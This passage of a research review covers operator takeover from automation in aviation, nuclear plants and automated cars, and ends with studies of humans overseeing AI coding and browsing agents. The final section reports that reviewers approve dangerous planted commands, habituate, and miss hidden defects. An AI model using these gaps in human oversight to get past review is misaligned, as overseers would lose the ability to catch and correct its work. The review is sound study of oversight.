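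The fuller display increased workload. Aviators using it also scored lower on questions about what was happening and what would happen next. In another analysis, however, Vogl and colleagues describe the display as supporting foresight. They recommend sparse displays during busy phases, with explanations available on request.

Both recommendations may be right for the people they concern. The aviators already had four tasks to watch, and the display gave them a fifth thing to look at. A driver whose car is steering itself has attention to spare until the takeover request. After that, she is more like the aviators, and a panel explaining the automation could keep her from looking at the road. The Army display also explained why the software was moving tasks around, which would not help a driver spot a stopped car. To find out whether displays improve emergency takeovers, researchers would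 need to make the automation fail and compare how well people recover with and without the display.

### Checking on the operator and giving the work back

Cameras that monitor attention address missed signals. They address lost awareness less fully, because someone who is looking at the road may still not be thinking about it. Another approach is to measure how well the operator monitors the automation. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, combined this measurement with a periodic return to manual control.

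Participants in one experiment tracked a target and managed fuel by hand for three 30-minute sessions while automation handled the engine gauges. One group took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took over, and control groups left the gauges automated throughout. Everyone detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual control, both groups that had used it detected significantly more.

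The improvement appeared after the automation had resumed the task, with up to 40 minutes still to go, so a short period of manual work can improve the monitoring that follows. The manual work may have reminded people to check the gauges or taught them what normal readings looked like. Detecting a failure is only the first of the five steps, and the experiment did not test how well people dealt with an emergency afterwards.

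Lyu, Li and Lee, in *The Effects of Adaptive Automation on Pilots' Flight Control Performance*, did test that. Twenty-six students each made two flights in a light-aircraft simulator, and the engine stopped after 42 minutes both times. On one flight, the autopilot flew until the engine stopped. On the other, the students took over for two minutes after 10 minutes and again after 30. Half the students made the flights in the opposite order. The table shows how far the aircraft tilted between the engine failure and landing.

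| Measure | Autopilot throughout | Two manual spells |
|---|---|---|
| Average roll angle | 9.2° | 6.4° |
| Average pitch angle | 6.9° | 5.8° |
| Variance of roll | 251 | 127 |
| Variance of pitch | 115 | 59 |

All four figures were better with the manual spells, and every difference except the one in average pitch was significant. The three significant p-values were between 0.027 and 0.041, so none would pass the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that researchers often use for four tests. The scores also measure how level the aircraft stayed, not whether it reached a good place to land.

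The students' eye movements may help explain why the manual spells might have helped. Even while the autopilot was flying, those who had the spells looked at the instrument showing the aircraft's attitude 139 times on average, compared with 61 times on the other flight, and looked out of the window less. They may have been following the flight more closely or just expecting to take over again soon. They also had four minutes of recent practice, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of awareness, expectation and skill.

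Flying by hand does not always make problems easier to notice. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, pilots flying by hand noticed ice building up slightly sooner than they did with the autopilot on, but the difference was marginally significant. They did not notice an engine failure any sooner. Some hand-flying pilots were late to notice a problem, apparently because they had been correcting for it without realising. This suggests that a skilled pilot's corrections can mask a developing fault, just as an autopilot's can.

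*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled 35 studies of adaptive automation, which changes how much it does. Compared with fixed automation or manual work, its average benefit was 0.35 standard deviations for performance, 0.30 for safety measures such as noticing failures and recovering from them, and 0.50 for workload. An effect of 0.30 means the average person with adaptive automation did better than about 62% of people without it.

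These figures warrant caution because all three confidence intervals are exactly 0.50 wide, which would be a surprising coincidence if they came from separate calculations on different sets of studies. The comparison groups also mix fixed automation with manual control, and the case for periodic manual control depends mainly on the comparison with fixed automation.

Giving work back to people also has drawbacks. Every return to manual control is another takeover, and a driver who bought an automated car so they could read will not want to take over every 20 minutes. Johnson found that performance improved least, and least consistently, when the system changed its level of automation in response to the operator's mistakes. In experiments by Sauer and others that Johnson cites, this sometimes made people more tired and anxious, perhaps because it felt like a reprimand.

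### Who should start the change of control

*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes adaptable automation, in which the person decides when to change the division of work, from adaptive automation, in which the machine decides. If operators lose track of who is doing what, letting them decide when to change the division should help.

Montgomery tested this on 17 students, who had to keep two water reservoirs within limits, click on bars that turned red, and watch four gauges. The computer could take over only the gauges. A "mode error" meant pressing a gauge key while the computer was handling the gauges.

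When students turned the automation on and off themselves, they made mode errors in 1.4% of the display updates that occurred under automation, compared with 6.1% when the computer turned it on and the student turned it off, and 9.4% when the computer did both. But students who did all the switching dealt with only 86% of the gauge signals, compared with 95% when the computer turned the automation on after poor performance on any of the tasks. Students who controlled the switching kept the gauges under manual control more often, partly because they earned points only for signals they dealt with by hand.

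In a second experiment, with 18 students, Montgomery tried a compromise in which the computer signalled when to switch and the student pressed the key. Students made fewer mode errors this way than when the computer turned the automation on by itself. *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* reports that performance with a simulated robotic arm also improved when the machine switched by default and the operator could overrule it.

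The Army aviators, too, understood the situation much better when they confirmed each transfer than when the software imposed it, and confirming did not measurably increase their workload. They also spent less time looking at the tasks the computer was doing. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as well-placed trust, but it could equally be the start of complacency, depending on how often the automation needed checking.

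These results apply more to planned handovers, such as at a motorway exit, than to emergencies, when the driver can't choose a good moment to take over. The students in Montgomery's experiments also made the less dangerous kind of mode error, since they acted when they didn't need to. A driver who wrongly thinks the car is still steering makes the more dangerous error of not acting when she needs to.

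#### Workload after the switch

Even a well-designed change of control may take some effort. In the third experiment of Rowan's *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences* (2023), 40 people did flight-like tasks for 20 minutes while the tracking task switched between manual and automatic. Their pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort, were larger in the 30 seconds after a switch than in the 30 seconds before. The difference was not significant over windows of a minute or more. Rowan concludes that workload stays raised for at least 30 seconds after automation turns on or off.

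This is some of the most direct evidence that a change of control itself takes effort, because the comparison includes changes that gave people less to do as well as more. The figure of 30 seconds is less certain, because the average over 30 seconds would be higher even if pupils widened for only the first ten. Rowan's measurements also raise doubts about what pupil size indicated. A summary table lists the left pupil as smaller at low workload, but the averages in the text are 3.45 millimetres at low workload and 3.40 at high.

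The extra effort had no measurable effect on performance in the 30 seconds after a change. The software scored performance only in five-second averages, so it could have missed a brief lapse. But a lapse that short would be closer to a laboratory switch cost than to the long struggles that some accident reports describe.

### Handing over control gradually

Control can also pass to the operator in steps, or the operator and the machine can share it for a while. This is meant to reduce the sudden jump in effort, but the laboratory evidence is not encouraging, because the students in Devlin's study did no worse after sudden rises in workload than after gradual ones.

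A partial handover may help simply because it leaves people with less to do. In Wei and Wieringa's experiment, students' performance fell least in the session where the computer kept control of the most parts of the process after the change. Because the students had less to do in that session, the results provide little evidence about whether taking over in steps is better than taking over all at once.

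In a car, sharing the steering also leaves the driver less time in full control. If she has seven seconds and the car shares the steering for the first three, she has full control for only four. Those three seconds may let her feel how the car responds while it still keeps her in the lane. But she also has to know how much of the steering she controls, and Montgomery's students lost track of a much simpler division of work. Gradual sharing therefore seems more promising for planned handovers, where the driver can spare a few seconds.

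### Practising failures

Training helps with faded skills and, if the failures practised are unexpected, with surprise. Advani, a speaker at an aviation training conference quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, said that simulators usually do not train flight crews for automation failures. In the simulator the automation is either on or off, and instructors cannot reproduce the slight faults and deviations that are harder to recognise.

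A pilot who practises only complete, obvious failures learns what to do once she knows what is wrong. Landman's pilots had that kind of practice, yet they skipped steps when the stall surprised them. Training for surprise would have to vary what fails and when, so that pilots also practise working out what has happened. A fair test would use a failure that neither the trained group nor a comparison group had practised. Otherwise, the trained group might only have learned to recognise that failure.

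Repetition alone may help drivers, as it did in Russell's steering experiment, but it is unclear how long the benefit lasts. George Nasser, who led the Macquarie research, thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to train when they buy a car and would rather improve the design.

Automation that regularly gives work back might keep people in practice without formal training, but there is little evidence that it does. None of the studies Johnson pooled measured skills over a long period. Two tested people on manual work afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other found that manual performance declined slightly after adaptive automation.

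### The cliff-edge principle

Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, argue that designers should avoid most of these handovers. Under their cliff-edge principle, a person stays in active control of a task until automation can do all of it reliably without a person on standby, and the designer then goes straight to full automation. On a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), a car would stay near the bottom until it could jump to 5.

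Their reasoning builds on Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" and on James Reason's version of the same problem. Operators must be in practice to take over, but they cannot stay in practice if the automation does the work. Better warnings may reduce this conflict but cannot remove it.

In the meantime, Young and Stanton would use the same technology to inform people. Adaptive cruise control uses sensors to maintain a car's distance from the one ahead. Young and Stanton would instead use those sensors to tell the driver how close she is or how fast she is closing, and let her control the speed. If the system failed, she would lose some information but would already be driving. They accept automation for tasks that need little conscious thought or exceed human abilities, such as stability control. They also mention that better information could make drivers less careful. For example, drivers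 who can see further at night might take less care.

The evidence on intermediate automation does not support their strictest statement, that anything between human and automatic control "only causes problems for system performance". In experiments with Kiris and with Kaber, Endsley found advantages in leaving people part of the decision. According to Johnson, Kaber and Endsley also found in a 2004 experiment that intermediate and adaptive automation improved performance and supported awareness, compared with both fully manual and fully automatic control.

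The 2014 meta-analysis by members of Wickens's team suggests that the trouble starts when automation begins to choose the action. That supports Young and Stanton's preference for systems that inform, and their warning about systems that do nearly everything. But it also implies that some partial automation below that point is useful, so the levels between 0 and 5 are not equally bad.

Even where people take over badly, partial automation may still prevent more accidents than it causes. Let m be the accident rate with manual control, r the rate while the automation is working, f how often it needs someone to take over, and p the proportion of takeovers that end in an accident. Partial automation is safer overall if

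r + fp < m

Suppose, as an invented example, that manual control leads to 10 accidents per million hours and automation leads to 5 while it is working, but a person must take over 20 times per million hours. If 10% of those takeovers fail and cause accidents, the total is 7, so partial automation is safer than manual control. If 40% fail, the total is 13 and partial automation is more dangerous. The two are equally safe at 25%. Measuring only takeovers in an experiment is therefore not enough to decide whether to automate.

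Young and Stanton recognise this objection and cite modelling by Kalra and Groves, which suggests that automated vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. They reply that such estimates may leave out the harm automation does to human performance, and so assume too low a value for p in the formula.

The other half of the principle is hard to apply literally because it requires "perfect reliability" before full automation, and no machine is perfectly reliable. A designer has to decide what failure rate is acceptable and what the machine should do when it fails. If a car can stop itself safely when the driver doesn't respond, a missed takeover request need not cause a crash, and the driver's first few seconds matter much less.

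## Rules on how long a human must be given

UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that drive themselves on motorways and similar roads, requires the car to be able to stop itself if the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request. The car must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins to stop. Nuclear engineers design plants to stay safe for about half an hour without the operators' help, while American aircraft makers could assume that a pilot would act immediately. Human reactions in the three jobs don't differ as much as these times do. The times depend mostly on how quickly harm arrives and what the machine can do by itself, and much less on measurements of people.

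### Half an hour in a nuclear power station

The clearest account of the nuclear practice is *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. If a fault could become dangerous within about 30 minutes, safety systems should start automatically and keep the plant safe for those 30 minutes without human action. A designer might achieve this with a larger tank of cooling water.

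Operators may act sooner. They can start a safety system early or try to repair a failed one, but the design should prevent them from switching off a system that is working correctly and still needed.

ONR states that the 30 minutes is "not based on a systematic analysis" of how long operators need. That time would vary by plant and fault. The number is meant to make designers install automatic systems large enough that safety does not depend on hurried decisions. ONR assumes that errors are most likely just after a fault begins, when operators are under stress, face many alarms and do not yet fully understand the situation. The popular claim also predicts early errors, but ONR's reasons for expecting them are closer to surprise and lost awareness than to difficulty switching from monitoring to acting.

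Regulators differ over when the half hour begins. ONR counts from when the operator receives an indication of the problem, whereas the association of Western European nuclear regulators counts from the event that caused it. If an alarm sounded five minutes after a pipe broke, the operators would have 30 minutes after it under ONR's approach and 25 under the association's. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* gives 30 minutes for control-room actions and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant as examples of a minimum.

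ONR also accepts exceptions. A safety analysis may assume that a crane driver will respond much faster, because she is already controlling the load, the possible faults are few and obvious, and the right action is always to stop. The half hour also doesn't apply to severe accidents that the plant's safety systems aren't designed for, but ONR tells inspectors to treat claims that operators will act early in these accidents with considerable caution, since operators have experienced them only in exercises and limited simulations.

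The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered a new time rule for more than twenty years and decided against it. According to NRC's *Item B-17*, staff estimated the rule's benefits in 1982 by assuming that trained operators would fail once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, compared with once in 10,000 for automatic controls. They called their approach subjective and said a more detailed analysis could change the estimated value for money by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. In 2000, the staff proposed closing the question without new requirements because plants had since improved their training, simulators and emergency procedures.

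The American nuclear industry has its own standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, which calculates a time for each action. The 1984 edition used simple timing tests with conservative margins to decide whether an operator or an automatic system should start a safety function, according to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*. The next edition, ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), has separate intervals for diagnosis and for the operator's action. In outline, a designer may credit the action if

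diagnosis time + action time ≤ time available

That edition's stated aim, as reproduced by GlobalSpec, was to keep the times within the range of "empirically valid response times", which is a stronger claim than ONR makes for its half hour. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers validating and tracking the time limits. Testing a limit with real crews is better than relying on a general figure, although crews, like pilots, may do better when they know they are being tested.

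### How one wrong diagnosis uses up the margin

In an invented example, a tank of chemicals heats up as they react. The cooling pump fails when the liquid is at 80 °C, and the temperature then rises by 0.5 °C a minute. After 60 minutes it reaches 110 °C, above which the reaction runs out of control. The standby pump needs 15 minutes to stop the rise, so the operator must start it within 45 minutes of the failure.

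The table gives the operator's total time in two cases. In the first, she realises that the pump has failed. In the second, she thinks a valve has stuck, goes to open it by hand, and waits for the temperature to stop rising.

| Step | Right first time (minutes) | Wrong first time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments detect the fault and sound an alarm | 2 | 2 |
| Noticing the alarm | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnosing | 10 | 10 |
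| Deciding | 4 | 4 |
| Acting | 8 | 8 |
| Waiting to see whether the action worked | – | 5 |
| Diagnosing again | – | 6 |
| Deciding again | – | 2 |
| Acting again | – | 8 |
| Total | 25 | 46 |
| Margin before the 45-minute limit | 20 | −1 |

The operator is quicker the second time but still starts the pump a minute too late, and the liquid has reached 110.5 °C by the time the pump takes effect. A 200-millisecond delay from switching tasks, as measured in the laboratory, would be about one six-thousandth of the original 20-minute margin, so it would hardly matter in a process this slow. Switching tasks could matter here only if it made her choose the wrong diagnosis.

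Under ONR's method, the designer could not assume that the operator is ready at minute 17. The half hour starts with the alarm at minute 2, so the analysis assumes that she begins to act at minute 32 and finishes at minute 40. The plant passes with five minutes to spare. The 15 minutes between when she is probably ready and when the analysis assumes she begins to act are a reserve for slow thinking and mistakes.

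Suppose instead that the pump had to start within 35 minutes. The estimated total time for the steps would still leave a ten-minute margin, but the plant would fail ONR's test, so the designer would have a strong reason to make the standby pump start automatically.

Even a half-hour allowance doesn't guarantee time to recover from a wrong diagnosis, as the example shows. The wrong action may also make the fault worse, a possibility that engineers must assess under the IAEA's design requirements. If the operator's first action made the temperature rise by 0.75 °C a minute from minute 25 onwards, she would have to start the pump by about minute 33, which would give her eight minutes to correct her mistake instead of 20.

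### Ten seconds in a car

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, the first version of the regulation, in 2021, applied up to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version raised the limit to 130 km/h. The regulation applies on roads that have a barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The car must handle the driving, including failures, but may ask the driver to take over.

Under the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), a car that warns its driver to take over must wait at least ten seconds for a response before starting a minimum risk manoeuvre. People usually describe this as giving the driver ten seconds. The car keeps driving during that time, and it must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. In the manoeuvre, it switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. After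 a severe failure, however, it may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

Before an event that the car knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must ask early enough that it could still stop in time if the driver did nothing. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, that requires at least

36.1 × 10 + 36.1² / (2 × 4) ≈ 361 + 163 = 524 metres

if the car maintains its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at the 4-metre limit. The whole sequence takes about 19 seconds, and the driver can take over at any point in it. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator, who needed almost 26 seconds, would have found herself in a stationary car.

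An unexpected event, such as roadworks, may leave much less time, because the car doesn't have to request a takeover until it detects the problem. A car that detects a blocked lane 200 metres ahead while travelling at 130 km/h would reach it in 5.5 seconds at that speed, before the ten seconds were up. But the car is allowed to slow down while it waits for the driver, and it must avoid any collision that it can safely avoid. Braking at 3.3 metres per second squared would stop it in time. The driver's response would then determine whether the journey continues, but preventing a crash would not depend on that response alone.

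The clauses that set the ten-second period cite no experiment. Ten seconds is within the range that simulator researchers have recommended, but participants in their studies usually had to avoid an obstacle without the car's help.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available. She must be in her seat with her belt fastened, and the car must have detected at least two separate signs in the last 30 seconds that she is available, such as blinking or using a control. These signs can show that she is awake, but not that she knows what is on the road.

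When the driver responds to the request by taking hold of the wheel, the car must also confirm that she is attentive before it hands over control. Looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors counts as being attentive. This check should stop some drivers from taking over while still looking at a phone, if the camera can distinguish that from looking at the road or mirrors. After the handover, the car may also help with the steering and gradually reduce that help, though this is one of the design ideas with the least evidence so far.

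#### Laws without a number

In Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Regulatory scheme for automated vehicles* directs the government to set requirements so that, as far as reasonably practicable, the transition period is "long enough" for the person to prepare and take control. The Act does not give a figure. Anyone who might legally be in charge, including a disabled person, should be able to perceive the request. The car must also deal safely with someone who fails to respond. This wording makes more allowance for people who are slow to take over than a fixed number does, but officials still have to decide how a manufacturer can show that a period is long enough.

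The UN's vehicle standards forum approved rules for fully automated driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It does so in a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence. The session reports in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) describe less reliance on strict pass-or-fail criteria and more on the safety case and on monitoring cars in use.

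The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027 as the starting date, but governments can still object. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so, and the new regulation will not take effect if more than a fifth of the participating countries object. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the UN forum also approved a parallel global technical regulation, which countries must put into effect through their own rules.

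A safety case can be more demanding than a fixed number because it has to fit the particular car, but it can also hide weak evidence. The European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for guidance on testing the fallback response, encourages manufacturers to justify their choice and number of scenarios. It also removes references to numbers of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. A test with few users can miss serious failures, a problem that also limited Landman's experiment with 20 pilots.

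Drivers of partially automated cars, such as those with Ford's BlueCruise, have no comparable protection when the system misses a hazard. The UN's separate regulation on driver assistance leaves responsibility with the driver. Its text on EUR-Lex includes a warning that drivers are likely to trust a better system more and may supervise it less. The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* that hands-off driving requires people to monitor the system for long periods and then intervene in a split second. As a result, drivers may have almost no time to respond to a danger their car cannot detect, even though a car that can stop without them may give them ten seconds.

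### "Immediate action" in the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed the following March, killing 157. On both flights, a sensor wrongly indicated that the wings were meeting the air at a steep angle. The false reading activated MCAS, software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. Pilots could counter the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

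NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions that Boeing made about pilots when it assessed this hazard. Pilots would readily recognise a movement they had not commanded and be able to counter it with ordinary use of the controls. They would not need exceptional skill or strength. They would take immediate action to reduce the heavier control forces, and would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. Boeing based these assumptions on US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, which said "immediate" rather than giving a number of seconds.

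Because Boeing expected pilots to respond in time, it classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The category determined how strict the safety requirements for the design would be.

Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose going down, and could feel the controls getting heavier. But Boeing didn't simulate the faulty sensor behind the movement. In the accidents, the same fault also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and made the two sides of the cockpit show different speeds and altitudes, so the crews had several problems to diagnose at once rather than one.

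Three crews faced this fault, and each responded differently. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew countered several nose-down movements before the captain switched off the electric trim, which stopped MCAS. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again, and the crew completed the flight. The next day's crew countered the movement more than 20 times in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few.

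The Ethiopian captain began to correct the trim about three seconds after the first movement ended. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling back on the controls. Judging by the data, the electric trim was on again about half a minute before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

MCAS worked only during manual flight, so these pilots were not taking over from an autopilot, and a switch from passive monitoring to active control cannot explain what went wrong. All three crews corrected the trim once the fault appeared, much as Boeing had assumed. Boeing also assumed that they would quickly recognise the fault as a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for it, but that assumption failed. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a runaway stabiliser by its continuous movement. MCAS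 moved the stabiliser in bursts, with pauses after the pilots' corrections, which may have made the fault harder to recognise.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. It recommended, among other things, that manufacturers be required to assess such alerts together. A joint FAA and industry study had already found in 2002 that there was no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB thought that better methods probably existed by 2019, but that certification did not require them.

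Three flights cannot show how much harm the extra alerts did. A direct test would give comparable crews the same MCAS failure and add the extra alerts for only some of them. But Boeing's simulator tests could not support its assumption either, because they left out the conditions most likely to make pilots respond slowly or incorrectly.

### When the person does not act

The three fields differ in what protects people while the operator is still thinking.

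| Field | Time for the person | Protection during that time | If the person still does not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, under ONR's guide | About 30 minutes from the first indication | Automatic safety systems | The systems continue for as long as their capacity allows |
| Cars under UN Regulation 157 | Usually at least 10 seconds | The car keeps driving and can brake for hazards | The car stops itself |
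| Boeing 737 MAX, as first certified | "Immediate" action | The pilots' own control of the aircraft | MCAS can keep the nose down, with no automatic rescue |

Heat in a nuclear plant often builds up slowly enough that designers can give operators half an hour by adding a bigger tank or another automatic pump. A car at 130 km/h would travel 65 kilometres in that time, much farther than its sensors can detect. But it can stop in nine seconds, so its designers can protect people without waiting for the driver to understand the situation. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so unless its designers make the fault harmless or have another system deal with it, the outcome depends on the pilots' diagnosis, regardless of how many seconds the certification guidance allows.

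Stopping a car can also be dangerous. Under Regulation 157, a car that can change lanes during the manoeuvre must look for the safest place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder. A car without that ability may stop in its own lane. The Fords in San Antonio and Philadelphia hit cars that were stationary in their lane. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) contains a proposal for the new UN rules, under which cars should aim to stop in a safe location whether or not they rely on a person as a fallback. A car that stops in its lane to protect its own inattentive driver could leave the driver behind with only a few seconds to avoid it.

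## Studies of people overseeing AI systems

AI agents are programs that carry out a task in many steps, such as changing code, running commands or filling in web forms, while a person supervises. Pausing one halfway through a spreadsheet usually creates no new danger, unlike stopping a car in its lane. Most research on how well people supervise agents dates from 2025 and 2026 and involves programmers. Nearly all of it studies people who approve or check a steady stream of work. Few studies measure what happens when someone must suddenly take over a half-finished task, which is the situation closest to a driver's.

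### Approving one request after another

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. This does not show that users are careless, because if only one request in a thousand is dangerous, someone who reads every request could have almost the same approval rate as someone who reads none.

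A better test is to plant a dangerous request. Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This fall resembles a vigilance decrement, but it may have other causes. Anthropic does not report how many harmless requests the testers refused, so they may have stopped reading or become more reluctant to say no. If Anthropic did not choose the position of the dangerous command at random, the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who read least from the start. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing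 most of these requests with an automatic check, which gave it an interest in showing that people do badly. But even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands when working on their own code, they would still miss more than half.

Users are more critical of plans. They reject 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval, though perhaps often because they want something different rather than because they have spotted a danger. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they do some of their oversight in advance, by setting limits and planning the work with the agent. Users may therefore give more thought to an intervention point at the planning stage than to dozens of small ones later.

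As people gain experience with an AI coding agent, they let it do more alone but also interrupt it more often. According to Anthropic figures reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. Interruptions rise from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The new strategy may be a good one, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how often users failed to step in when they should have.

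Most organisations still limit how long agents run without human intervention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and others of 86 systems in use, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

### More work than the reviewers can read

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it is added. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to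 21%.

On these figures, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds (3.1 × 21/39 ≈ 1.7), slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, and approved most of the extra ones without comment. This looks more like a limit on how much people can read than a loss of vigilance.

The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes afterwards. This is some evidence that quality did not suddenly fall, but He and colleagues point out that it would not reveal undiscovered defects or code that had become harder to maintain.

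Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, analysed 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents to see whether individual reviewers changed over time. The reviews were done by 400 people over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between the first tenth of reviews and the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

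Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because a reviewer who had good reason to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. However, they counted comments rather than measuring how closely reviewers inspected the code, and even a careful reviewer has less to comment on when the code is better. They did not measure whether the agents' code improved. The change was also modest. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a later analysis of the same collection of reviews, puts it at 0.25 standard deviations and suggests it may be too small to show up in the wording of reviewers' comments.

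### Defects that nothing announces

Researchers can measure what reviewers miss only in an experiment with known errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check that explained the problem in two others, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in the remaining two. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

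Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Drivers face a similar difference between hazards that their car warns them about with a chime and hazards that it has not detected.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the code, so five more minutes of checking would not necessarily have caught the missed defects. How participants used the time may matter more. They spent 62% of it without typing when they dealt with the defect, compared with 43% when they missed it, which would fit with stopping to read and think.

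A visible failure may make people more careful only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks involved only six people, and the study's overall totals imply one more catch than the two groups contain. If that catch belongs to the smaller group, the difference is no longer statistically significant.

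Programming skill had a clearer effect. Beginners in the programming language resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. In the researchers' earlier interviews, one regular user said their own coding was "getting rusty" because they left everything to AI. If that is common, people could lose the skill that best predicts whether they catch an agent's mistakes, much as Bainbridge expected plant operators to lose theirs.

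The experiment provided no evidence of a harmful jump in effort. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not differ reliably between tasks with visible failures and tasks with none. But the researchers compared whole tasks lasting several minutes, so they could have missed a brief reaction.

### Coming back to a half-finished task

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a takeover study. It reports three experiments with 12 people each. The AI agent used a web browser to run errands and answer questions, and recorded its steps. In the first experiment, participants supervised three tasks at once and could take over the browser at any time.

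In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the children's price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed the estimate but failed at a later step, and none of them reached the right answer, although they had no emergency to deal with. Participants also found the agent's record long and repetitive. One said that after missing a point, "it's hard for me to go back".

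In the second experiment, participants imagined returning to a completed task and used three kinds of summary to judge whether the agent's answer was right.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Written answer with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

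Each summary came with different questions, so easier questions may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps looked reasonable. Endsley and Kiris's participants had a similar problem when they relied on a program's decisions. In the third experiment, an improved display helped people find errors faster but did not make their judgements meaningfully more accurate. Those who missed an error were also more confident than before.

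None of these studies measures a sudden takeover. The work was either already finished or done while the participant watched, and nobody had a deadline. A direct test would stop an agent partway through a task, after it had made a mistake, and have participants take over. One group would have watched the agent from the start, a second would be seeing the work for the first time, and a third would have done the same work by hand. Researchers could then compare how long each group took to understand the problem and how often they made it worse.

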